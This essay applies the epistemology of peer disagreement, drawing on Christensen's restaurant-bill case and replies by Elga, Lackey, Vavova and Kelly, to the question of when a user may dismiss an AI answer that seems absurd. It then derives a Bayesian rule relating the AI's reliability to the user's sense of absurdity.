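# When an AI's answer seems obviously wrong: may the user dismiss it?

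## The restaurant bill and the question it raises about AI

The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy that studies how people should respond on learning that someone else has reached a different answer to the same question. It usually deals with disputes between people, such as two doctors who read the same file differently, two forecasters with the same weather data, or philosophers who have argued about religion or the mind for decades. Many people now also put questions to AI systems that answer correctly more often than they would themselves. Occasionally the AI gives an answer that looks ridiculous, and the user has to decide how much that should count against it.

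### Two restaurant bills

A standard example in this literature comes from the philosopher Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. You are one of five friends at dinner who agree to add a 20% tip to the bill and split the total evenly, whatever each of you ate or drank. Everyone can see the bill. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. One of your friends also does it in her head and is just as confident that each share is $45.

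You and she have divided bills this way for years. You nearly always agree, and when you have disagreed, she has been right as often as you have. Neither of you is especially tired tonight or has had noticeably more wine or coffee than the other, and neither felt surer than usual about this sum. Christensen holds that in this case you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He thinks, a little more tentatively, that you should end up giving the two figures roughly equal credence (degree of belief). He compares the situation to a pair of watches. Yours is a year old, has kept good time and shows 4:10. Your friend's is the same make and age, has the same good record and shows 4:20. At least one of them is wrong, and wearing one gives you no reason to trust it over the other.

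In a variant of the case, your friend announces that each share is $450. That is more than twice the whole bill, since five shares of $43 come to $215 with the tip. Christensen thinks you can keep roughly the same confidence in $43 and the same very low confidence in $450. He allows a tiny adjustment for the remote chance that somebody ordered a very expensive bottle of wine without your noticing and that you also badly misread the total.

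Most people find both verdicts natural. It is harder to say why they should differ, because the friend and her record are the same in both cases. Christensen explains the difference by how reliable the kind of checking behind each answer is. He wants his explanation to respect the principle, now known as Independence, that you should assess someone who disagrees with you without relying on the disputed reasoning.

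Philosophers call the friend in these cases a peer, meaning someone as likely as you to be right about the kind of question at issue. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, points out that this is an idealization, since two people hardly ever have exactly the same evidence and ability, and that in practice we treat people as peers when they seem roughly equal.

Conciliatory views hold that disagreement with a peer should move you far from your own answer. The most prominent version tells you to split the difference. Croce explains that if one partner is 80% confident that last year's holiday was in Italy and the other is 40% confident, both should move to 60%. Steadfast views hold that you need not move far. Richard Foley, whom Christensen quotes at length, defends such a view, arguing that another person's opinion no longer gives you reason to change yours when the two conflict, because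 from your point of view that person has become unreliable. The drawback, as Croce notes, is that you have to downgrade the other person. If you stick with $43, you can't still regard your friend as equally likely to be right about this bill.

### An AI in the friend's place

In both dinners, the two diners are equally good at arithmetic. Suppose instead that you photograph the receipt and ask an AI system that gets this sort of calculation right more often than you do, and it answers $450. The system is then a more reliable judge, meaning a person or system more likely than you to be right on that kind of question.

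The phrase "that kind of question" needs care. Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, also defines an expert relatively, as someone more reliable than you in a domain, and he ties the domain to a method as well as a subject. An astronomer can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson, but once the comet is visible in the night sky, she is no better at seeing that it has come back.

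When one party is more reliable than the other, the usual advice is simpler than it is between peers. The less reliable party should generally move toward the more reliable one, and according to Croce the current dispute is over whether she should defer entirely or weigh the better judge's opinion together with her own reasons. The conciliatory view also supports moving toward the more reliable party. *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* describes its rule as moving your opinion in proportion to your trust in the other party. If you expect a peer to be right in half of your disagreements, you move halfway, so if you expect an AI to be right in nine out of ten, you should presumably move nine-tenths of the way.

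If you mechanically apply the rule that led you to take your friend's $45 seriously, you must now believe that the share is $450. Hardly anyone would pay that. The AI's record is a better reason to accept this answer than your friend's record was, but the answer is just as preposterous as when she gave it. How much should its preposterousness count against the AI's record?

Lange's (2025) *Epistemic Deference to AI* asks more generally when people should defer to AI. Lange argues that some systems already qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are demonstrably more reliable than the people who consult them, and he gives the reading of medical scans as one area where AI is sometimes more accurate than doctors. He also writes that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and that users cannot follow their reasoning. This creates a difficulty that is absent from the restaurant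 case, since a listener can notice when a human expert who is out of her depth hesitates or contradicts herself. Lange's description fits a program that labels X-rays better than it fits a chatbot, which gives reasons at length. But those reasons can be fluent and still miss the point, so the user may have little to go on except the content of the answer.

One case of this spread on social media in February 2026. Somebody wants to wash a car, the car wash is 50 meters away, and the question is whether to walk or drive. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reproduces one such reply, to a version with a distance of 100 feet, in which the assistant said that starting the car, pulling out and finding a spot would take longer than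 the walk. That is no doubt true, but walking would leave the dirty car at home.

The mistake was common. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a vendor's own test, only five models answered correctly across repeated trials. Later models made similar mistakes. In July 2026, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) published 1,145 similar questions in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, each with an impossible premise hidden behind distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the twelve models they tested, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. The team deliberately selected questions that made a strong model fail, however, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary user will get such an answer.

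The car wash question is rather too easy a test of whether users may overrule a better judge, because the average person answered it more reliably than most of the AI systems. Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive, a higher success rate than 48 of the 53 models achieved. Cases like the photographed receipt are harder, because the AI really is better at that kind of question and its answer still looks impossible.

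### What it is for an answer to seem absurd

Grundmann calls such answers "outrageous". His examples include a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, a television forecaster who predicts a rain of potatoes, and a calculator that displays 2 + 2 = 5. In his version of Christensen's dinner, the bill totals €242 and a friend puts each share at €450. He then considers several definitions of the term and finds most of them inadequate.

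Mere disagreement is not enough to make an answer outrageous, because two people whose sums differ slightly do not find each other's answers outrageous. Distance from your own answer doesn't explain it either, since 5 can be an outrageous answer despite being very close to 4. Grundmann spends longest on the idea that an answer is outrageous when you are highly confident that it is false. This covers all his examples, but he rejects it because a person can accept an answer that still seems outrageous to her. He describes a student in an introductory logic course who finds an argument plainly invalid. The instructor tells him it is valid but has no time to explain. Grundmann thinks the student ought to take her word for it, and the student may well do so while the argument still looks invalid to him. Similarly, someone who knows she is looking at an illusion has the right belief about what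 is in front of her, even though it still looks otherwise.

On Grundmann's definition, a judgment is outrageous for a person at a given time if and only if she then has a strong impression that it is false. An impression is weaker than a belief. An AI's answer that seems absurd to someone in this sense may still be true.

The references to a person and a time matter because a claim can seem outrageous to one person but not another, or to the same person at one time but not later. Grundmann observes that the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism may strike medical scientists as outrageous, but not opponents of vaccination. Before he worked out relativity, Einstein might have found it absurd to deny that two events are either simultaneous or not, but afterwards he would not have. The car wash question shows the same variation. Of Opper's 10,000 respondents, 28.5% chose to walk. Some of them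 may have clicked too fast, but it is hard to believe that the answer seemed absurd to them when they chose it.

Grundmann concludes that outrageousness is a psychological property. A user who calls an answer absurd is, strictly speaking, describing her own reaction. Her reaction may still be good evidence about the answer, depending on how often false answers provoke it compared with true ones.

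### Three responses to an absurd answer

In this report, a verdict is an AI's definite answer to a question that has a right answer. "$450" is a verdict, while advice on choosing a career usually is not. Dismissing a verdict means giving it little or no weight because it seems absurd. People who do this often go back to their own answer at the same time and decide that the AI can't be trusted about much else. Each of these steps needs its own justification.

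In the restaurant case, rejecting the AI's answer means concluding that the shares are not $450. The bill's total is enough to establish this, because a share can't be larger than the whole bill.

The total doesn't support keeping your own answer of $43, because shares of $41 and $45 would also be well below it. Your confidence in $43 still depends on your mental arithmetic, which is no more reliable than it was before you asked the AI. In Grundmann's euro version, a diner can be extremely confident that the share is not €450 but only moderately confident in her own figure of €48. If you get sums like this right four times out of five, $43 is still about 80% likely to be right after you see the absurd answer.

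Your friend's answer might even leave you less confident in your own. Her $450 is ten times $45, and people do misplace decimal points. If she did, she meant $45, not your $43. In that case, a diner who reasons "that's absurd, so it's $43" ignores the one useful thing in her answer, a reason to check whether the share is $45.

This gap is easy to miss when a question has only two possible answers. If walking to the car wash is wrong, driving is right, so a user who rejects one answer has settled on the other. Rejecting an answer to an open question doesn't show which answer is right. A doctor who rules out an AI's bizarre diagnosis still has to find out what is wrong with the patient. And often the user has no answer of her own to go back to, since she asked because she did not know.

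Trusting the AI less on other questions is an even larger step. IBM describes skeptics on social media who took the car-wash replies as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all. Whether or not they are right, they were drawing a conclusion about thousands of questions from one answer. People do this all the time, and *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) formalizes the habit as the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), which is a person's belief about whether model f will answer question x correctly after she has seen how it answered a different question x′.

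The habit works well only if a model's strengths and weaknesses follow the pattern people expect. The paper compares two hypothetical models. The better one can do everything the other can, plus multivariable calculus, but neither can do single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The better model can still produce more errors in use, because people who have seen it handle multivariable calculus will naturally give it single-variable problems too. The same habit can also make a user miss good answers. Someone who first saw this model fail at single-variable calculus would probably never try it on multivariable calculus, where it would have been right.

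## Why a friend's absurd answer may be rejected

Nearly everyone agrees that you may reject a friend's claim that each share of a $215 bill is $450. Philosophers have disagreed about the reason since Christensen published the case in 2007. The reason matters for AI because a justification that depends on facts about friends may not apply to a machine.

The problem starts with Independence, a rule Christensen states in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Under this rule, when you are deciding how far to trust someone else's belief about a claim P, so that you can settle whether to change your own mind, you should do so in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial ...".

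The purpose is to rule out a circular argument. At the ordinary dinner, where your friend says $45, you could reason that the share is $43, so she is wrong tonight, and her answer gives you no reason to doubt yours, however good she normally is at this. That argument assumes your answer is right, which is the question her answer was supposed to bear on. Christensen points out that a non-expert could use it to dismiss a whole crowd of people he regards as experts. An AI user could use it to dismiss every answer she disagreed with, however good the AI's record was.

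Adam Elga, another defender of conciliatory views, shows the absurdity with horse races. Suppose you and a friend who judges races as well as you do watch a long series of close finishes, and nobody tells you the official results. If you were entitled to be 70% sure of yourself each time you disagreed, you would end up almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you never learned which horses won.

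The same circularity can arise when nobody disagrees with you. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, describes a medical resident who works out a drug dose and knows he has been awake for 27 hours. It would be irrational for him to reason that the patient's chart supports that dose, so fatigue hasn't affected him, even if the chart does support it.

### "It's more than the whole bill"

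If someone asked you why your friend is wrong that the share is $450, you would say that a share can't be larger than the total. Christensen notices that this is also why you are so confident that the share isn't $450. You seem to be judging her by the reasoning in dispute, just like the diner who says "it's $43, so she's wrong". It is hard to see why this would be allowed for $450 but not for $45.

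Christensen uses a story about a lottery to argue that your much greater confidence in the $450 case does not explain why you may reject your friend's answer. The lottery has a million tickets, each printed with three six-digit numbers whose sum is the number entered in the draw. Your friend has a ticket. You add up her numbers in your head, compare the result with the newspaper and find no match, so you remain at least 99.9999% sure that she has lost. Then she does the addition herself and announces that she has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should drop a long way, even though it was extremely high and reasonable.

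Christensen therefore looks at how each person reached an answer. In the lottery case, you and your friend both know the odds and did the same mental addition. One of you added wrongly, and it is as likely to be you as her.

Besides doing the arithmetic in your head, you have compared the $450 share with the total bill. Schoolchildren learn to use this kind of common-sense check to catch their own mistakes, and it goes wrong much less often than mental arithmetic. Your friend's answer suggests that she hasn't made the comparison. The best explanation is that she made a mistake in the calculation and didn't check the result. Christensen adds that if you had come up with $450 yourself and then compared it with the bill, you would have rejected it. So the check deserves more trust than the calculation, no matter who did the calculation.

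He thinks this respects Independence because you are relying on facts about your reasoning rather than on the reasoning itself: you made the comparison, such comparisons rarely go wrong, and she probably didn't make it. In the 2018 lecture he suggests telling the two apart by asking whether you could have made the assessment before seeing the problem. You could have decided on the way to the restaurant that, if only one of you checked a figure against the total, you would trust that person.

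Christensen concedes in *Formulating Independence* that the Independence principle is hard to state precisely. Suppose you know your friend is bad at sums with 7s in them, and tonight's bill has three 7s. You may surely take this into account, although you learned it by reading the same figures you used in your calculation. So Independence can only require you to set aside your reasoning from the bill to your own answer, not the bill itself.

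Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving, two critics of Independence, devised an example that shows why he cares about the distinction. You and a friend who is equally good at such tests are taking a multiple-choice test with decoys, which are wrong answers designed to look right. On a question about dice, you are about to choose C when you notice that it counts a 2 twice, so you choose A. Your friend chooses C. It seems fine to conclude that she fell for the decoy, and the critics say you may do so simply because C counts the 2 twice.

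Christensen replies by changing the test so that half of the trick questions have correct answers that look like decoys. Suppose also that when you thought in the past that you had caught your friend falling for a decoy, she was right as often as you were. The explanation "She counted the 2 twice" comes to mind just as vividly as before, but it no longer justifies dismissing her answer. You must have been justified in the original test because people who seem to have spotted a decoy there are usually right.

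### What if she has checked too?

This explanation of the $450 case depends on your friend not having compared her figure with the bill. Suppose you point to the total and she says, seriously, that she has already looked at it and each share is still $450. Discussing a similar case in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, Bogardus (2009) argues that even if you knew she had used the same reliable procedures as you, you still shouldn't give her answer the same weight as yours, so a difference in procedure can't be the whole explanation. Christensen had accepted that, to the extent that you have evidence that an equally informed friend reasoned as you did, you lose your grounds for preferring your own answer.

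Lackey (2010), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that how much you have to revise a belief when someone disagrees with you depends on how much confidence in it was justified to begin with. When that justified confidence is very high, you can also use what she calls personal information, which is what you know about your own state of mind but not about the other person's. In one of her examples, a friend insists that 2 + 2 = 5. You know that you are sober and paying attention, but you are much less sure that your friend is, so it is reasonable to conclude that something has gone wrong with her.

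Christensen adopts the idea, extends it to cover jokes and lies, and applies it to a case he calls Careful Checking. You and your friend are again working out shares of a bill that you can both read clearly. This time you do the sum on paper, check it, and repeat it in several ways on a reliable calculator. You feel alert and get $43 every time. Your friend, whom you also saw writing and pressing buttons, then assures you that she worked slowly, felt clear-headed and got $45 every time. Many people think that you need hardly reduce your confidence in $43, and Christensen largely agrees. A $45 share would not be absurd for this bill, but it is bizarre that two people who both checked so carefully got different answers.

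He explains the case without using the figure of $43. One person is extremely unlikely to get the same wrong answer by every method, so two people who have both checked in this way are extremely unlikely to sincerely announce different answers. Since you and your friend have announced different answers, something odd must have happened. One of you may be drunk, having a psychotic episode, only going through the motions of checking, joking, or lying as part of a psychology experiment. You can rule out most of these possibilities in your own case, because you know for certain that you aren't joking and you would probably have noticed if the walls had seemed to move. You can't rule them out nearly as well for your friend, so the fault is more likely to be hers.

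But you also know that you are sober and serious when you do a sum once in your head, and there you are supposed to give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence. Christensen says the difference comes down to which explanations are still available, rather than how confident you are in your answer. When two people do a sum in their heads, an everyday slip is by far the most likely reason for a disagreement, and being sober and sincere doesn't show that the slip wasn't yours. Knowing that you aren't joking helps only a tiny bit, since jokes were never a likely explanation. Repeated checking makes slips very improbable, so most of the explanations that remain are strange ones, which your personal information helps you rule out.

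You have good reason to reject a friend's answer of $450 even if she says she has checked it. If she agrees that the bill is $215 and that there are five equal shares, an honest mistake is no longer a believable explanation. She may be teasing you, or unwell, or using the word "share" in some unusual way. Christensen thinks that deliberate teasing alone is far more likely than a sober disagreement about whether 2 + 2 is 4.

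But the argument is limited because it depends on what you don't know about her. If she is sincere, she has the same sort of information about herself and can reason in the same way about you. Your case also weakens as you find out more about her. If she came home with you, passed every test of sobriety you could think of and repeated her carefully checked $45 in the morning, Christensen's reasoning would give you less and less reason to prefer $43, and eventually you would have to add up the bill again with someone else watching.

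### What you would have said before dinner

Elga reaches the same conclusion about the $450 without a list of odd explanations. On his account, which Bogardus sets out and criticizes, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been if you had set aside your detailed reasoning about the sum and known only the circumstances of the disagreement. These can include how much coffee each of you has drunk, whether you had paper to write on, and how absurd each of you finds the other's answer. Before the bill arrived, you would have said that if your friend came out with a figure that struck you as insane, you would probably be the one who was right. So when that happens, you should think you are probably right.

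A friend can be your peer and still be the one who is probably wrong when her answer seems absurd to you. Suppose the two of you have disagreed about forty bills. In thirty-two cases your figures were close, and each of you was right half the time. In four cases her figure seemed ridiculous to you, and she was wrong. In the other four, yours seemed ridiculous to her, and you were wrong. Each of you has been right twenty times, so she is your peer on bills in general. But she has been wrong every time her figure seemed ridiculous to you, as it does tonight.

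Elga's account can also cover a friend who says in earnest that she has checked. You include that among the circumstances and ask again who would probably be right. On his account, you may even have to move toward her view. In one version he considers, she finds your answer just as insane as you find hers, and what you should conclude depends on what you would have expected beforehand. If the two of you had often quarrelled like this and each had conceded about half the time, you should now think she is as likely to be right as you are.

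Bogardus finds this deeply implausible. He thinks you are entitled to believe that the $450 is wrong "come what may", whatever the record of your past disagreements. He supports this with a stranger case, in which a neuroscientist has wired your brain to another person's so that you both have the same bodily sensations and report them equally well. You feel intense pain, as if you had stepped in a bear trap, but the other person sincerely reports that there is no pain. Bogardus says you should go on believing that you are in pain, regardless of how often she has been right before.

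His explanation is that you sometimes "just see" that something is true, such as that a share can't be larger than the bill, without relying on memory or a chain of calculation. If your friend doesn't see this, she lacks evidence that you have. If she does, then either you aren't really disagreeing or her mind isn't working properly tonight. None of these cases involves a peer who has reached a different answer from the same evidence.

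The bear trap example is persuasive, but perhaps because it is about pain, where it is hard to imagine being mistaken. It is much easier to be wrong about whether you have just seen a truth of arithmetic or logic. Christensen describes two people with what is sometimes called savant syndrome, who can tell at a glance, with great but imperfect accuracy, whether an eight-digit number is prime. When one "sees" that a number is prime and the other "sees" that it isn't, neither can settle the matter by appealing to how clear it looks. Grundmann's logic student, who finds a valid argument plainly invalid, would no doubt also say that he just sees it. Bogardus may be right about people who really do see the truth, but his account doesn't much help someone tell whether she is one of them. Elga's question about past cases is more useful to her, and he would recommend backing down over the $450 only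 to someone with a history that hardly any diner has.

### Whether being sure protects you

Lackey's account relies heavily on justified confidence. People often put the idea more crudely, saying that if you are really sure, and rightly so, you needn't worry about someone who disagrees. In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong objects to the stronger form of Lackey's view. On what Besong considers its most straightforward reading, personal information always breaks the tie in favor of a person whose high confidence is justified, which would excuse dogmatism in some disputes. For example, when two equally good experts in mental arithmetic disagree, both may be justifiably very confident, and each may know that she herself is sober, but neither should ignore the other.

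Vavova (2010), in *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys*, argues that high confidence is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify rejecting a friend's answer. To show that it isn't sufficient, she imagines two people splitting a dinner bill, both excellent at percentages. One puts down $19 and the other $23. Both were rightly very sure of their answers, but after seeing the disagreement they should be much less sure.

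The opposite case is more useful for thinking about AI. You are bad at math, and worrying about the tip makes you even worse. You put down $19 without much confidence, and your companion puts down $230. Vavova says you may dismiss the $230. She thinks this is plausible even if you believe your companion is better at math than you, because it is still more likely that your companion is joking or drunk than that you owe $230. So someone who is bad at math may reject an absurd answer from a more reliable judge. But Vavova's reasons, that the companion may be joking or drunk, are again facts about people.

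You might reply that the unconfident diner is still confident that $230 is wrong. Vavova agrees that this is a better version of the idea. Lackey (2010) argues that a firmly justified belief can protect a weaker one from disagreement, which allows a similar reply. Here the firm belief would be that neither of you can owe far more than half the bill, and the weaker one that you owe $19. But Vavova thinks that any explanation based on confidence alone leaves out what you expected beforehand, and she illustrates this with an example about marbles.

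Suppose a trustworthy person tells you that all 100 marbles in an urn are white, and the first one you draw is black. You should be shocked, and you have to give up your belief. If you had believed that 97 were white, you would be somewhat surprised and should become slightly less sure of the number. If you had believed that half were white, a single black marble would hardly matter. Disagreement works the same way on Vavova's account. When the evidence is clear, you expect nearly everyone to agree, so a sincere dissenter matters a lot. When the evidence is murky, as on whether the death penalty deters crime, you should already know that sensible people disagree and have lowered your confidence, so one more dissenter gives you little reason to lower it again. Vavova's later paper, *Confidence, Evidence, and Disagreement* (2013), concludes that factors which justify low confidence in a claim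 also make disagreement about it less significant, so disagreement can be more troubling when your confidence is well founded.

By this reasoning, it seems the $450 answer should worry you a lot, because it would be very surprising if a friend sincerely believed that one share was larger than the bill. Vavova answers that you also have expectations about what kinds of disagreement are likely. You expect a friend who says this to be joking or drunk more than you expect them to believe it soberly. She compares it to finding an article about Bat Boy, a creature from the supermarket tabloids, in the *New York Times*. You normally trust the paper, but you would assume that it was April Fools' Day. The $450 answer is surprising, but it isn't a good reason to change your mind, because it probably isn't a genuine disagreement.

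Vavova says only that, given what you expect, it isn't rational to treat your friend's disagreement as genuine. If you had ruled out jokes and drink, her reasoning would seem to give you reason to doubt your own answer, since you would be facing sincere disagreement where you expected none. You ought then to wonder whether you had misread the total, or whether some of the bill was on the back. An earnest "I've checked" is stronger evidence of sincerity from a friend who never teases than from one who likes to.

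### Using the bill itself

All these explanations go to some lengths to avoid the simplest reason for rejecting the $450, which is that the bill shows it to be wrong. Kelly (2010) thinks that the evidence you started with keeps its force after you learn that someone disagrees. On his Total Evidence View, what you should believe depends on that evidence together with the opinions of others. (The same name also covers a view about authorities, on which you weigh an expert's judgment together with your own reasons.)

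Kelly defends this with an example of two peers whose evidence supports 20% confidence in some claim. One judges the evidence correctly and is 20% confident, while the other misjudges it and is 80% confident. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that they should have to revise equally when only one responded properly to the evidence. On his view, the restaurant bill is overwhelming evidence against $450, and your friend's word is nowhere near enough to outweigh it, even if she earnestly says she has checked.

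Christensen accepts that the two peers aren't equally rational, but he thinks conciliation can allow for this. Splitting the difference is the right response to one piece of evidence, the other person's disagreement. It doesn't correct earlier mistakes, so the peer who misjudged the evidence has a further reason to revise their belief. Kelly also argues, in a later paper, that total evidence is enough to explain why circular dismissals are wrong, without the Independence principle. Once an expert has told you that you are mistaken, your evidence as a whole no longer supports your belief, so you can't use that belief to argue that she is mistaken.

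Christensen answers with a puzzle about mathematics. The figures in front of you settle the answer whatever anybody thinks, so if that evidence keeps its full force, why should another person's opinion count at all? Kelly had already recognized the puzzle. He argued that nobody should be perfectly confident of a calculation even before meeting dissent, so there is no special difficulty about how dissent can lower that confidence further. He granted that there must be some explanation of how it does so, but saw no reason to think that the explanation has to include Independence. Christensen supports Independence by comparing two math tests. The first is multiple-choice with five options, and you know that the correct letters are random, so before reading question 8 you have 20% confidence in C. You then read that it asks for 2.5 × (9 − 3), see that C is 15, and become practically certain of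 C. On the second test, you do the same calculation and write down 15. Then you learn that somebody had slipped you a drug that makes people get such calculations wrong four times out of five while feeling clear-headed. Your confidence in 15 should fall to around 20%.

In both tests you have figures that determine the answer and a statistic of one in five. The arithmetic overrides the statistic on the multiple-choice test, but the reverse is true on the test involving the drug. Christensen thinks something like Independence explains the difference, because the drug gives you reason to doubt your arithmetic, and redoing it can't remove that doubt.

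Kelly's view explains why a diner who has read the bill correctly is entitled to stand firm. Its practical weakness is that it doesn't help him tell whether he has read it correctly, since a diner who has misread it also believes that the evidence is on his side.

Lord (2013) goes further and argues in *From Independence to Conciliationism* that Independence is false. In his example, you have moved into an apartment where someone called Adams used to live, and her mail keeps arriving. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, has seen the letters and reasonably believes that Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do. Lord thinks it is obvious that you may discount Priscilla's belief for the same reasons that convinced you she is wrong. A defender of Independence can reply that you may discount it because you have more evidence than she does. Lord compares this to having a referee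 who stays silent when you mention that you have more evidence but blows a whistle as soon as you say what it is, a combination he finds bizarre.

Lord admits that Independence may allow the right verdict about Priscilla, but complains that it forbids a perfectly good reason for reaching it. Christensen answers that you first need independent grounds, such as having more evidence, to decide whether to take the other person's opinion seriously. After that, you may use everything you know, including Lord's reason, to explain where she went wrong. He tests this with a weather forecaster, Wendy, who has the same data as you and an equally good record. You predict rain and she doesn't. If you could dismiss people simply by citing your data, you could dismiss Wendy. Since you can't, he concludes that citing the data wasn't what justified you in the mail case either.

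Christensen's reply is strong only as far as the verdicts go, because Lord's referee is still an awkward figure.

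## How to calculate what a feeling of absurdity is worth

Elga asks who is probably right when a friend's figure strikes you as insane. When the figure comes from an AI instead, a user can calculate the probability that it is right from the AI's reliability, how often correct answers seem absurd to her, and how often wrong ones do. She can do this before she sees the problem, so the calculation passes Christensen's test.

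### From counts to a formula

Let r be the AI's reliability, the share of its answers to this kind of question that are right. Let h be the hit rate, the share of its wrong answers that seem absurd to this user, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of its right answers that seem absurd to her. An answer can be right or wrong and can seem absurd or not, which gives four possible outcomes, like the four Swets (2000) counts when a radiologist decides whether a patient has cancer. The rates in the examples below are illustrative unless a study is named.

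Suppose the AI gets 98% of restaurant bills right, so out of 10,000 bills it gets 9,800 right and 200 wrong. Half of the wrong answers (h = 0.5), or 100, seem absurd to the diner because one share is larger than the total or comes to a few cents. The others are off by a dollar or two, and she doesn't notice. Occasionally a right answer seems absurd too, because she misreads the total or forgets that two people left early and paid separately. Say this happens with one right answer in 2,000 (f = 0.0005), which is about 5 of the 9,800. Then about 105 answers seem absurd to her, and 100 of them, or about 95%, are wrong.

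The same steps work for any rates. The share of all answers that are wrong and seem absurd is (1 − r)h, and the share that are right and seem absurd is rf. The chance that an answer is wrong, given that it seems absurd, is therefore

(1 − r)h / [(1 − r)h + rf]

This is an application of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

Suppose the same person asks the same AI about probability puzzles, and it is again right 98% of the time. She has poor intuitions about probability, so 30% of the wrong answers seem absurd to her, but so do 30% of the right ones (h = f = 0.3). Out of 10,000 puzzles, 60 wrong answers and 2,940 right answers seem absurd. Only 60 of those 3,000 answers are wrong, or 2%, which is the chance of error she would have assigned before reading the answer, so the feeling gives her no evidence of an error. It may still be as strong as her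 feeling about the bill, and she may not be able to tell the two apart by introspection.

Her feeling could even be evidence that the AI is right. In some puzzles the wrong answer is the tempting one, so an AI's correct answers seem absurd more often than its errors do. If 10% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones seemed absurd to her, an answer that seemed absurd would be wrong only 0.5% of the time, and she should trust the AI a little more when its answer seems absurd.

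If an answer doesn't seem absurd, that is also evidence, but it is weak in the restaurant example. Of the 9,895 answers that don't seem absurd to the diner, 100 are wrong. An answer that seems fine to her therefore has about a 1% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for an answer she hasn't looked at.

### When the AI is too reliable for the feeling

An answer that seems absurd is more likely to be wrong than right if (1 − r)h is greater than rf. Dividing both sides by (1 − r)f turns this into a condition on the user's own reactions:

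h/f > r/(1 − r)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for every wrong one. At 95% reliability it is 19, so dismissing an answer that seems absurd is right more often than wrong only if wrong answers are more than 19 times as likely as right ones to seem absurd to the user. At 99% reliability they must be more than 99 times as likely. The diner's ratio for bills is 1,000, well above the 49 she needs. Her ratio for the puzzles is 1, so an answer that seems absurd to her is no more likely to be wrong than any other.

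A ratio high enough to justify dismissing one AI's answer may be much too low for a better AI. In the table, half of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones seem absurd to the user, so her ratio is always 50.

| Reliability of the AI (r) | Ratio h/f needed | Chance that an absurd-seeming answer is wrong (h = 0.5, f = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 85% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 34% |
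| 0.999 | 999 | 5% |

Her judgment is as good in the last row as in the first, but there are far fewer mistakes for her to catch. If an AI is 99.9% reliable, 10,000 answers include 10 wrong ones and 9,990 right ones. Of these, 5 wrong answers and about 100 right ones seem absurd to her. An answer that seems absurd therefore has about a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.1% for answers overall, and that may be reason enough to check a drug dose again before acting on it. But if she concluded that the dose was wrong, she would be mistaken about 19 times out of 20.

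von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, recall the standard medical example, breast cancer screening with a test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, then of every 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and 99 without it test positive, so only about 7% of positive tests are right. Even physicians often answer 80%, which is the share of cancers the test detects. People tend to underweight how common the condition is, a mistake known as base rate neglect. An AI user would make the corresponding mistake if she reasoned that wrong answers seem absurd to her fifty times as often as right ones, so an answer that seems absurd is almost certainly wrong, without considering how rarely the AI is wrong.

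Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, complained that publications about psychological tests almost never gave base rates, which made it difficult to know whether using a test led to more correct decisions than relying on base rates alone. A user can likewise ask whether acting on her sense of the absurd gives her more correct answers than accepting everything the AI says. Suppose she puts 10,000 yes-or-no questions to a 99% reliable AI, and her rates are those in the table. If she accepts every answer, she ends up with 100 mistakes. If she reverses every answer that seems absurd, she corrects 50 of the AI's mistakes but spoils 99 of its right answers, so she ends up with 149 mistakes.

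This fits poorly with how researchers talk about good use of AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition on which people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Users who do well by accepting everything an accurate system recommends don't qualify, because they are merely complying. That standard is sensible for system designers who want people to catch errors, but it is poor advice for the user with the 149 mistakes, at least until she gets better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

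The same formula works with measured rates. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in which people made two-way judgments, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was a deepfake. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. It disagreed with the person's first judgment in 34% of cases and was right in about 62% of those. For at least half of their refusals to switch to be correct, people had to be about 1.6 times as likely to refuse when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They refused in 80% of the disagreements where it was wrong and 66% of those where it was right, a ratio of about 1.2. As a result, only about 43% of their refusals were correct, even though they rejected wrong advice four times out of five. These rates aren't measurements of h and f, because people can stick to an answer for many reasons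 besides finding the alternative absurd.

Berger and colleagues distinguish between a person's ability to tell good advice from bad and her inclination to reject advice of any quality. A single hit rate combines the two. Users have some control over their inclination, because the feeling of absurdity comes in degrees and they can decide how strong it must be before they dismiss an answer. Suppose a user finds 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right answers at least odd, but only 30% of wrong answers and 0.1% of right answers preposterous. If the AI is right 98% of the time, an answer she finds at least odd has a 22% chance of being wrong, and one she finds preposterous has an 86% chance. If she dismisses only the preposterous answers, she will miss most of the AI's errors, but she will usually be right when she dismisses an answer.

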